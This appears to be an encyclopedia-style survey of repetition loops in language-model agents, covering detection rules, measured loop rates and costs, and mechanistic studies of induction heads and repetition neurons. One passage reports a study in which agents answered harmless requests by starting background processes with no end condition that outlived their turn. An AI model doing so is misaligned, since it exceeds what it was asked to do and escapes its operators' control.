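# Repetition loops in autonomous language-model agents

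## What counts as a repetition loop in an agent?

A repetition loop is a failure in which an autonomous language-model agent keeps repeating earlier actions without gaining new information or changing the state of the task. For example, a browsing agent might click a dead link a dozen times, or a coding agent might run the same broken command until a limit ends the run. Extreme cases are easy to recognise, but a general definition is harder because agents that are working well also repeat actions.

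### How an agent runs

A language model produces text by autoregressive generation. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks one, appends it to the text and repeats, so each token depends on all the text before it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding, and higher values give less likely tokens more of a chance. In an agent, temperature controls how varied the actions are. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026), which studies agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard, runs one of its models at temperature 0 by default and samples at 0.7 to get alternatives to an action on which the model is stuck.

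To act, the model writes a tool call, which is an action with its arguments, such as a search query or a shell command. A program around the model, called the harness, executes the call and adds the result, called the observation, to the history. The model then runs again on the longer history. This execution cycle is the most common design among the eleven coding agents whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines. Programmers often call it "the agent loop", which is different from a repetition loop. In Lee and Choi's desktop agents, the model receives the task, the current screenshot and four recent ones, and writes an action such as a click at given coordinates. The harness performs the click and takes a new screenshot. The run ends when the model outputs DONE or reaches the step limit, a fixed cap on the number of turns.

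The history grows with every cycle, but the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven coding agents, lets its list of messages grow and relies on the window being large enough. Other harnesses replace older history with a summary or a shortened version, which is called context compression. The full sequence of actions and observations in one run is its trajectory, and most definitions of a loop are rules applied to a trajectory.

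### A rule for looping actions

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give a rule that a program can apply without any human judgement. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation it returns. A function $\kappa$ canonicalizes the call, which means that it removes differences of whitespace and argument order. The signature of the step is the pair

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$$

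and the step is a looping action if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i < t$. Both halves must match, and the observation must match byte for byte. A run loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs that do. The earlier step can lie anywhere in the run, and the rule takes no account of whether the agent eventually solves the task.

The worked example comes from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into tasks for tool-using agents. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It has one tool that finds an unvisited server and another that marks a server as visited. The agent searches from row 3, column 0 and gets back the cell 3,0. After some other useful work, it repeats the search twice and gets 3,0 both times. The first search has a new signature. The other two match it, so they are looping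 actions. The search can only return the same cell until the agent marks that server as visited, which it does later in the run, breaking the loop. A loop in this sense can therefore be a short stall in an otherwise productive run.

### The forms a loop takes

The server search is an example of exact repetition, the simplest form of loop. Other forms differ in what repeats, and the exact rule detects only some of them. The traces below are invented.

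| Form | Trace | Steps the exact rule flags |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | `open("prices.html")` → page text; `open("prices.html")` → same page text | The second call |
| Retry of a failing call | `run("report.py")` → "no module named yaml"; `run("report.py")` → same error | The second call |
| Oscillation | `click("Next")` → page 2; `click("Back")` → page 1; `click("Next")` → page 2; `click("Back")` → page 1 | The third and fourth calls |
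| Semantic loop | `search("Lyon train strike")` → five links; `search("rail strike in Lyon")` → same five links | None, because the wording differs |
| Repeated text in one response | "I should check the config. I should check the config. I should check…" | None, because there is no tool call |
| No stopping condition | `submit(draft 1)` → "revise"; `submit(draft 2)` → "revise"; `submit(draft 3)` → "revise"; and so on | None, as long as each draft differs |

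In real trajectories, agents sometimes keep repeating an action that has no effect. A browsing agent in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of how agents handle risky situations, keeps clicking the same page element, and one of Lee and Choi's agents keeps pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard is empty. In such cases the screen stays the same, but the agent gets no explicit sign that the action failed. Repeating a call that returned an error is odder, because the error message is in the agent's history. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines this behaviour in agents built on small models, which repeat a call directly after seeing it fail.

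In an oscillation, every action differs from the one just before it, so comparing each step only with the previous one would not detect the loop. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave language models a mechanical puzzle with four movable joints, in which the position of each joint determines whether the others can move. To account for longer cycles, they count as a loop any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in a trial, such as joints A, B, C and later A, B, C again. They do not compare observations, so their rule can flag a sequence that had a different effect the second time because the joints were in different positions. It also does not flag an agent that pulls one stuck joint twice and moves on. Chen and colleagues' rule would flag the second case but not the first, provided that pulling the stuck joint produced the same observation each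 time.

Semantic loops are the hardest to see in a log because every step looks new. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) includes a trace of a system that repeatedly redrafts its answer to the question "Are cypress and ajuga both genera?" Over four rounds, the draft grows from 16 words to 82, 110 and 162, while a measure of the change in meaning between successive drafts falls from 0.144 to 0.027 to 0.007. The later drafts are longer but mean nearly the same thing, and the quality score barely changes after the second round.

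A model can repeat text within a single response, before the harness has anything to execute. It may repeat one sentence until its output is full and never reach a tool call, so rules about steps don't cover this failure.

A run with no stopping condition can continue without repeating any content. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traces the fault to the path by which an agent's output triggers its next turn. If no turn cap, timeout, retry limit or budget covers that path, an ordinary execution cycle can continue indefinitely. A process outside the agent's own trajectory can also lack a limit. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no termination condition. Such a process may keep running after the agent has finished its turn.

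### Repetition that does useful work

Suppose a coding agent runs a test suite, sees two failures, edits a file and runs the suite again. The second call is identical to the first, but the agent needs it to find out whether the edit worked. The exact rule does not flag the rerun if the output changes, because "two failed" and "all passed" give different signatures. If the edit did nothing and the output is identical, the rule flags the rerun, even though the agent has learned from it that its fix was wrong.

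A definition can allow for this by considering what the agent did between the repeated calls. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) define "failure inertia" as two failed calls close together that share the same tool, error type and error fingerprint, with no action between them that changes the program or its environment. Two identical failures with an edit between them therefore don't count as failure inertia, even if the edit was a bad one.

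Repeated status checks on a slow build are harder to classify. If an agent starts a ten-minute build and checks its status every minute, it gets the answer "running" each time. Every check after the first is a looping action under the exact rule, yet the agent is right to wait. A user on Google's AI developer forum reported a similar-looking case as a bug. The agent started a command in the background, and the command finished; the user could see its output in the terminal. But the status tool kept returning "RUNNING", and the agent kept polling until the user cancelled the run. The two trajectories could be identical for the first ten minutes, so no rule based only on calls and observations can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires either a clock and an estimate of how long the build should take, or a second way to check the machine's state.

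Useful repeats are common enough that counting every repeated call as a loop gives a misleading total. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, with its history summarised, and classified its repeated calls by whether they returned anything new. Repeated calls that returned an observation the agent had already received made up 24.9% of all steps, and those that returned something new made up another 10.6%. A detector that looked only at the calls would therefore have overstated the number of looping actions by more than 40%. The untrained model's behaviour already partly reflects this distinction. It reissued the call in 51.7% of samples at points where trying again was reasonable because an earlier repeat had brought a different result, compared with 16.5% at points where it had been looping.

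An agent can still complete a task after repeating steps that look pointless. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. Such steps occurred in 44 of 134 simulated household tasks, and the agent still completed 14 of the 44. Among tasks with repeated steps in two other sets, it completed 7 of 51 cooking tasks and 3 of 64 MapReader tasks. Repetition is therefore a much worse sign on some tasks than on others.

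### Where the exact rule goes wrong

The exact rule misses a repetition if the wording or the output changes at all. For example, a command that prints the time along with "connection refused" produces a new observation on every attempt. Chen and colleagues tested a looser match for observations and, separately, a stricter match for calls on the runs from which they drew training examples. Treating observations as equal when they were at least 90% similar raised the number of examples from 9,403 to 10,265. Comparing calls without canonicalizing them lowered it from 9,403 to 9,294. This suggests that near-identical outputs matter somewhat on CodeGym and that formatting hardly matters. But CodeGym's tools return short, clean values, and the result could be very different for a terminal full of timestamps and process numbers.

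Excluding near-duplicates leaves a larger gap. These are calls to the same tool with different arguments that either return the same observation or differ only by a small edit. They made up 34.3% of actions in the summarised runs, more than exact loops did. Chen and colleagues leave them out, arguing that they behave like ordinary probing. With the full history available, tasks with near-duplicates had lower odds of failure than tasks without them (an odds ratio of 0.68), while exact loops were associated with higher odds (1.62). But repeated calls that returned *new* observations, which they class as productive, were associated with failure even more strongly (2.00), which weakens their argument. Hard tasks probably lead to longer runs, which give an agent more chances to repeat any kind of call, so these ratios are poor evidence about which repeats do harm.

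A broader definition catches more loops but leads to more mistakes. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a step loop as a group of consecutive steps that repeats the same action or *intent* without advancing the task. This covers the reworded search, but applying it requires judging intent and progress with either a similarity threshold or another language model. In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues found that tool names alone could not separate reasonable iteration from a loop, because an agent may alternate between editing and testing whether it is making progress or stuck. They then labelled each step by its function, such as "edit" or "test run with failure", and flagged any sequence of labels that occurred three times in a row. A language-model judge, shown the surrounding steps, still rejected 19 of the 48 flagged cycles.

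The exact rule also raises false alarms. An agent may read a configuration file early on, lose the text when the harness summarises the history, and open the file again forty steps later to check the exact wording of one line. The rule flags the second read because the observation is byte-identical, but the model needed it because the text was no longer in its context window. The rule can also wrongly flag actions that change something but return only a bare acknowledgement. An agent that presses "Add" twice to put two items in a basket, and sees "OK" both times, has done what it set out to do. Lee and Choi guard against such errors by having the model confirm that it is stuck whenever a simple rule fires.

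Researchers also disagree about how many repeats make a loop. For Chen and colleagues, one is enough. *MIRAGE-Bench* starts at the third identical action, which it treats as already beyond normal human trial and error. The *agent stuck detector* in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, triggers after three failures of the same action or six cycles of an alternation. Yang and colleagues require three identical calls in a row. They first tried two, but found that the unassisted model DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved on by itself in all three cases where it made the same call twice in a row. In the server-grid run, Chen and colleagues count two looping actions, but only two of the three searches are consecutive, so Yang and colleagues' threshold would not flag them.

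## How often do agents loop, and what does it cost?

Published rates of repetition in agents range from about 1% to more than 90%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count. Some report the share of runs that contain a loop, some the share of steps that are repeats, and some the share of failures they attribute to repetition. A 40-step run with one repeated step counts as a looping run under the first measure, but adds only one repeat in 40 steps to the second.

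### Early counts

*AgentBench* (2023) tested 27 language models as agents in eight environments, including a Linux terminal, an online shop and a simulated household. It sorted runs into five outcomes by how they ended. The main reason for unfinished tasks was "Task Limit Exceeded", which covers both runs that reached the maximum number of turns and runs in which the model repeated itself for many turns. Its share ranged from 0% in a card game to 82.5% in lateral thinking puzzles, where the agent asks yes-or-no questions to work out a strange story. Chen and colleagues summarise the benchmark as finding that agents exceeded the limit mainly because they repeated earlier content. The outcome shares alone cannot show this, because the category also includes agents that asked sensible questions until they ran out of turns.

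In *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024), language models had to steer several agents across a grid to their goals. The models had no trouble making legal moves, and almost all failures came from taking far too many steps. In 77% of failures, the agents had begun to oscillate in one area of the map, and in the rest they took long detours.

In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several agents work together. One category is step repetition, in which an agent repeats earlier steps without making progress. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives step repetition's share as 15.7%, compared with 6.2% for stopping too early. When it applied the taxonomy to agents built on three newer models, step repetition was the most common failure for all three.

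### Rates in recent agents

Chen and colleagues ran several model families on CodeGym and applied the exact rule to all of them, which makes their figures the easiest to compare. With the full history available, the loop rate ranged from 21.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. Most models looped more when the harness summarised their history. Qwen3-8B's rate, for example, rose from 29.0% to 57.3%.

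Rates also vary widely between tasks. The same Qwen3-8B looped on 22.4% of queries in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, and on 96.5% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based set of school science experiments. Its success rate on ScienceWorld was 3.5%. On one set of 134 household games, it looped in 55.2% of runs in one harness and 79.0% in another, but the harnesses used different repeat detectors, so the gap may not reflect a difference in the agent's behaviour.

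A stricter threshold gives lower rates. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which covers tests of data leakage, fraud and cybersecurity, counts only cases where an agent makes the same call with the same arguments in at least three consecutive turns. This happened in 12.4% of samples for a model labelled F and 28.9% for one labelled E. The published example is an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal session three times. The rule does not take into account what each call returned, so if the command moves a character on a map, those three calls may not have been a loop.

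An agent can be good at choosing tools and still repeat itself. In a single-step test, Jev-1.13.0, the model in *Stop Going in Circles*, chose correctly in all 200 cases, each of which offered two to four documented tools and the option of calling none. In the household, cooking and MapReader tasks, where it had to act on results, it repeated steps in roughly a third to two thirds of runs, depending on the task set.

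Repetition looks rarer when measured per step. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that 21% of a browsing agent's actions were repeats on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, compared with 19% for an agent that wrote a full plan first. The harness stopped any run in which the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same observation, which cut short long loops that would have raised both percentages.

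Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, labelled 120 trajectories from three coding agents by hand. They counted a pair of consecutive actions as a repetition when the second action repeated the first with the same parameters and no new effect. Repetitions made up 10.6% of pairs for RepairAgent, 5.6% for AutoCodeRover and 1.2% for OpenHands. These figures leave out oscillations.

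Repetition is much more common among failed actions than among all actions. For the small models in *Feedback That Backfires*, 31% of failed actions were byte-for-byte copies of an action that had already failed in the same run.

### How looping runs end

Runs that contain a loop fail more often. Chen and colleagues compared looping and loop-free runs on CodeGym for six models, all with summarised history. On average, 59.5% of looping runs failed, against 33.4% of loop-free runs.

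| Model | Failure rate, runs with a loop | Failure rate, runs without | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% | 24.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% | 28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% | 35.9 |

The gap in failure rates between runs with and without loops widens as the models get better at the tasks. Qwen3-8B fails two thirds of its runs even when it does not loop, so looping cannot raise its failure rate much. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely fails without looping. Its rates imply that it looped in 103 of 300 runs, and that those runs included 49 of its 72 failures.

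Repetition was also more common in the coding agents' failed runs than in their successful ones. In Bouzenia and Pradel's sample, repetitions made up 11.3% of action pairs in RepairAgent's failed runs and 5.3% in its successful ones. The shares were 1.3% and 0.5% for OpenHands, and 7.3% and zero for AutoCodeRover. The zero is weak evidence because it comes from only about ten successful runs of roughly six steps each.

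### What the repeats cost

In the same CodeGym comparison, looping runs of Qwen3-8B averaged 6.5 looping actions and were 10.5 actions longer than loop-free runs. The looping actions therefore account for about three fifths of the extra length. The other four actions suggest that these runs would have been longer than average even without the loops.

The transcripts of the looping runs were also 11,000 tokens longer. That figure counts each token once, whereas an agent's model normally processes the whole history again at every step. Suppose the context holds $C$ tokens when the loop starts, each repeat adds $d$ tokens, and the agent makes $N$ repeats. The model then reads

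$$NC + d\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With a context of 10,000 tokens, 500 tokens per repeat and 100 repeats, this comes to 1,000,000 + 2,475,000, or about 3.5 million tokens. The transcript itself grows by only 50,000 tokens, so its length understates the reading by a factor of almost 70. The second term grows with the square of $N$, which makes long loops disproportionately expensive. At 200 repeats, the total is about 12 million.

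Prompt caching lowers the price. The provider stores the model's computation for the beginning of a prompt and charges less for that part when the next prompt starts with the same text. This reduces the cost of loops because each prompt is the previous one plus a short addition. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and only the newest 500 tokens in each call are uncached, the 100 repeats cost as much as 392,500 ordinary input tokens, about a ninth of the full price. The cost still grows with the square of the number of repeats. If the harness rewrites an early part of the history, everything after that point costs the full price on the next call. A harness that holds the context at 10,000 tokens by summarising it would limit the total input to a million tokens, but summaries make loops more likely.

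High token use is poor evidence of a loop, because a long history can use many tokens even when the agent rarely repeats an action. Bouzenia and Pradel report token totals from real runs, counting the input again at every iteration, as the formula does. OpenHands used an average of 1.2 million tokens per run over 29 iterations, while RepairAgent used 220,000 over 34. OpenHands hardly ever repeated an action, and its successful runs used more input tokens than its failed ones.

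The step limit largely determines how long RepairAgent's failed runs last. Successful runs took 22 iterations on average. Failed runs averaged 40, the limit, so nearly all of them must have used every iteration available. On one bug, the agent had a correct patch by iteration 6 but submitted an empty edit while trying to refine it. That mistake led it to conclude wrongly that its earlier fixes had not worked, and it continued until iteration 38.

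### Does looping cause the failures?

Looping runs would fail more often than loop-free runs even if loops did no harm, because hard tasks lead to longer runs with more chances to repeat a call. The chance of a repeat also rises from step to step. Chen and colleagues found that for Qwen3-8B with its full history, looping actions made up 2.3% of steps 1 to 5 and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20.

Some tasks are also more prone to loops than others. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ran with summaries, its history grew long enough to trigger summarising on 139 of the 300 tasks. In a separate run with its full history, the model looped on 33.1% of those 139 tasks but only about 11% of the others. So part of the gap in failure rates must come from differences between the tasks.

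Some tests have rules that tie repetition to failure. The WebArena harness ends a run after too many repeats, so the agent cannot recover. *AgentBench* lists prolonged repetition as one of the ways to fail. In such tests, a correlation between looping and failure partly reflects how the designers chose to treat loops.

Zenkri and Brock found a correlation of −0.69 between the share of trials with an action loop and the success rate on a mechanical puzzle. They were investigating why noisy readings of the puzzle seemed to help the agent, and they found that more noise went with fewer loops. Because they controlled the noise, the result suggests that loops lower the success rate. It does not prove this, since noise could also change the agent's choices in other ways.

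Agents that loop less do not always succeed more often. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found step repetition in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) tested agents built on diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many tokens together instead of writing them one by one. In one setting on household tasks, a method that made an agent retry less also led it to choose worse actions, and its success rate fell. With Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the loop rate from 57.3% to 63.3% and the success rate from 25.1% to 29.3%.

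Better evidence comes from suppressing the loops and measuring success again. Chen and colleagues added a blocker that refused to execute repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of Qwen3-8B runs that executed a looping action fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.3%. This result is inconclusive because the agent kept proposing the blocked calls. Its runs were almost as long as before, so the blocker did not free up steps for useful work.

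Training the same model on its own loops shortened its runs from 15.0 steps to 4.7 and cut the loop rate to 6.1%, but success was still only 25.9%. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average. Both the trained and untrained models succeeded in 30.1% of their runs on these tasks, but the trained one took 2.7 steps and the untrained one 13.0. For this model, looping seems to have wasted many steps without changing many outcomes.

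Larger models gained more from the same kind of training, plausibly because saved steps only help a model that can use them well. Success rose from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. However, training can change more than looping, so these gains can't be used to isolate the harm that loops do. For instance, at points where Qwen3-8B had looped, the trained version was much more likely to submit a final answer.

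Comparing looping and loop-free runs of the same task would remove differences in difficulty between tasks. Copying a run when a loop begins and making one copy take a different action would be better still. The comparisons across tasks support only the conclusion that loops are a useful warning of likely failure and that they waste steps whether or not the run fails.

### Do stronger models loop less?

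Loop rate is only loosely related to how many tasks a model solves. On CodeGym with the full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest loop rate, and Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only 17.5% of tasks, had the highest. But Qwen3-14B looped more often than Qwen3-8B (33.3% against 29.0%) despite solving far more tasks (54.0% against 31.7%). Gemini 3.1 Flash looped in 40.0% of runs, more than any of the Qwen models that Chen and colleagues tested in this setting.

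Run length may explain some of this. Qwen3-14B took an average of 14.4 steps per task and Qwen3-8B took 12.2, so the larger model had more opportunities to repeat a call. Llama-3.1-8B took 17.4. But loops also add steps, so these averages don't show whether longer runs caused the repetition or resulted from it.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found 86 instances of step repetition with GPT-OSS-120B and 36 with Gemini-3-Flash, but these are counts of events, not of runs with at least one repetition. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Model E restated the same plan without learning from feedback in 55.3% of samples, compared with 3.6% for Model F. However, Model F looped less partly because it gave up, which was its main weakness, so its lower rate is not good evidence of greater ability.

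Gemini 3.1 Pro is the strongest model named in these measurements, but newer flagship models had overtaken it by late 2026. None of these studies gives a loop rate for the newer models, which may well loop less on tasks the size of CodeGym's, where an agent has at most 30 turns. They could still loop often on the much longer tasks that developers now give them, because the chance of a repeat rose with every stage of a run in the models covered by Chen and colleagues' step-by-step data.

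## Why does generated text repeat itself?

Tool calls are generated text, so an agent may repeat them partly for the same reasons that language models repeat any text. Models did this well before developers built agents on them. Researchers have since measured how repetition grows, looked for the parts of the network that produce it and tried to suppress it. However, the experiments in this section used prose, lists and artificial sequences, not tool calls.

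### Repetition under greedy decoding

Decoding methods that aim for the most probable text, such as greedy decoding, tend to produce grammatical sentences with little variety, and the output often degenerates into repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) drew attention to this gap between probability and quality in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*.

Their remedy, nucleus sampling (also known as top-p sampling), changes the decoding but not the model. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches at least $p$, and draws one of them at random. If $p$ is 0.9 and the three most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the draw is among all three, because the first two add up to only 0.8. This excludes very unlikely tokens without always choosing the most probable one.

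### Self-reinforcement

Holtzman and colleagues had also noticed cases of positive feedback, where each repeat seemed to make the next more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They repeated a sentence 100 times in a model's input and recorded the probability the model gave to each token in each copy. With "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. Both follow "I love", but only the second has an earlier copy of the whole sentence before it.

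For a sentence of $L$ tokens, the average token probability in the $n$-th repeat is

$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P(x_{n,l} \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

where $x_{n,l}$ is the $l$-th token of that repeat. Xu and colleagues also counted how many tokens had become more probable than in the first copy, and how many of those were now the model's top choice. The last count matters most for greedy decoding, which will reproduce the whole sentence once every token in it is the top choice.

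The model had 750 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 Large, and was trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers gave it 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. In all three sets, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. All three measures kept rising with further repeats until they levelled off. Self-reinforcement means that the more often a passage has occurred, the more probable its next occurrence becomes. Because this also happened with random tokens, it cannot depend on the repeated text making sense.

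When a sentence was more probable to begin with, its probability rose faster with repetition and reached a high ceiling after fewer repeats. Greedy decoding is therefore especially prone to looping, because it selects for high probability. In one example, a model continuing a passage about a lunar crater wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over. People almost never write like this, and in the Wikipedia text only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

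### When is a loop an attractor?

Writers sometimes describe a repetition loop as an attractor, a state that a process tends to fall into and not leave. Whether that description is accurate depends on how the chance of escape changes with each repeat. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

Let $e_k$ be the chance that the model leaves the loop at the $k$-th repeat, given that it is still looping. The chance that it is still looping after $n$ repeats is

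$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

If the chance of escape stays at 0.2, this is $0.8^n$. It falls to about 1% after 20 repeats and keeps approaching zero, so escape is certain in the end. If the chance starts at 0.2 and halves each time, the product is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times \cdots \approx 0.65$$

and about 65% of runs never escape, however long they continue. Most escapes happen early. A run that is still looping after three repeats has only about a 5% chance of ever getting out.

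In general, some runs stay in the loop forever if the escape chances add up to a finite total. In the halving example, they add up to 0.4. Xu and colleagues' curves levelled off, which is closer to the constant case. If the ceiling is below 1, a model that samples its tokens will eventually leave the loop, but this may take longer than the output limit allows. Suppose a repeated sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999. The model completes another copy 98% of the time, so it escapes after about 50 copies, or 1,000 tokens, on average.

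Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a loop continues whether the next repeated token has a probability of 0.6 or 0.999. It ends only when a different token becomes the most probable.

### Induction heads

The measurements show that models copy from their context, and attention heads partly explain how. These components carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the tokens with the largest weights influence the head's output most. Induction heads are those whose weights make them continue a pattern that has already appeared.

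Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, illustrate this with the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", after which the expected token is "c". An induction head produces it in two steps:

1. The current token is "e". The head gives most of its weight to a token that came directly after an earlier "e", which is "c".
2. The head copies that token towards the output, which raises the probability of "c".

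Once the model has written "c", the same process makes "d" likely, then "e", then "c" again. In the standard account, the first step works because a head in an earlier layer has already added to each token a record of the one before it.

Models need this copying ability for in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) measured this dependence in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the induction heads by feeding the model random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated four times, and checking which heads gave weight to the right earlier positions. They then tested the model on five tasks. In one, the prompt contained ten labelled strings, some with a pattern such as "XHXH" and some without, and the model had to label another. Disabling 3% of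 the heads lowered the share of patterned examples that the model identified by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task. Removing the induction heads to prevent loops would therefore severely impair in-context learning.

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that induction heads come to dominate the output during repetition and crowd out the contributions of other heads. The first author withdrew the paper in December 2025, so the claim needs independent support, which other results provide only in part. When Doan and colleagues disabled the top 3% of induction heads at the point where a text began to repeat, the number of repetitive texts fell sharply. But the number rose again when they disabled more induction heads, and disabling randomly chosen heads also reduced repetition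 somewhat.

### Repetition neurons

Between its attention layers, a language model has feed-forward layers made up of neurons, units that each produce a single number called an activation. Hiraoka and Inui looked for neurons that become more active when text starts to repeat. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began, $a_n$, with the average over the 30 tokens after, $\bar{a}_n$:

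$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n$$

Only a few neurons had a large difference, and the activation of the top ones kept rising as the repetition went on. The last layer had the most of these repetition neurons, and the middle layers had a second, smaller peak.

To find out whether the neurons cause repetition, the researchers switched them off at the point where new texts began to repeat. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Most of the repetition therefore has some other cause, or can continue without these neurons. Activating the neurons made normal texts repeat, and was more effective than activating random ones. But random activation also produced many repetitive texts, which suggests that general disruption can push a model into repetition.

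Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which reinforce the copying. Disabling both lowered recognition of patterned examples by more than 90% in three of the five tasks, a greater loss than from disabling either alone. This is consistent with their proposal, but the same result could occur if the heads and neurons contributed separately.

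The side effects of disabling repetition neurons also depend on which layers they are in. Disabling 250 of them in the last fifth of the layers cut repetition by up to 40% but badly damaged in-context learning. Disabling those in the middle layers also reduced repetition, but scores on the pattern tasks fell only slightly, and BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, dropped by less than one point.

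Small models may be easier to push into repetition by activating internal features linked to it, where a feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports that activating such features had a stronger effect on GPT-2 small than on Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B.

### Two ways to reach the same loop

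Induction heads need something to copy, so they do not fully explain the first repeat. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared loops that arise on their own with loops that the prompt invites. They gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. The output began to repeat in 82% of cases. For each of these cases, they made a second prompt containing only the repeated passage, written twice. Both prompts led to exactly the same looping text, so the researchers could compare what happened inside the model.

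In the loops that arose naturally, the repeated tokens had high probabilities from the start. With the copied prompts, the probabilities were much lower at first and rose steeply once the passage had appeared twice. In natural loops, most attention heads pushed at least slightly towards continuing the loop, and none pushed strongly against it. With the copied prompts, a few heads contributed most of the push towards repetition, while some others pushed towards a different token.

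Two attention heads were active in both conditions. In natural loops, they peaked only at the second repeat, when the text already contained two copies of the passage. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a loop can start without copying and then trigger the copying mechanism. This would explain how a loop starts with nothing to copy and why it later becomes more stable. However, the researchers inferred each head's role from its output and did not switch any heads off, so they have not shown that these heads cause the loops.

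Sampling affected the two kinds of loop differently. When the input contained only a few repeats and $p$ was below 0.5, nearly all outputs still looped, but often on different text. In those cases the model had left one loop and entered another, a possibility the escape calculation above leaves out. With more repeats in the input, the copied prompts still produced almost the same loop even at high values of $p$, while the natural prompts produced more varied text.

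The difference between the two conditions was smaller in Pythia-70M. Pythia-6.9B gave broadly similar results to the 1.4B model, but they were less reliable because the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision.

### Can editing one neuron stop a loop?

If a few components sustain a loop, a small edit to the model might prevent it. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried this on Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when writing long factual lists. When asked to name all 88 constellations, E2B, the smallest of the four models, got most of the first 47 right and then filled every remaining place with "Volans".

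E2B looped in 13 of 128 test generations. Reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops, but the researchers had chosen the neuron using the same prompts and random seeds. On 96 new generations, the edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4, because it prevented 5 and caused 3. The model also stopped naturally less often, in 81 generations instead of 90.

When a model was stuck repeating the name of a constellation, the next word had a probability of 0.99997, and three layers in the middle of the network produced that prediction. Removing neurons in one of those layers only made the model settle on a different constellation. Removing a neuron in an earlier layer helped, even though that neuron changed the probability of the repeated word by less than 0.0001 at any one position. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that its small effect adds up over hundreds of tokens and gradually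 steers the text into the loop.

Edits to the other models changed between three and 1,062 neurons. The best edit for E2B changed two. With the best edit applied to each of the four models, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 new generations. The evidence that the researchers had found the right components varied, and for one model the chosen edit did no better than some random edits of the same size. Four of the six new prompts were rewordings of the original ones, so the edits may not help on other kinds of task.

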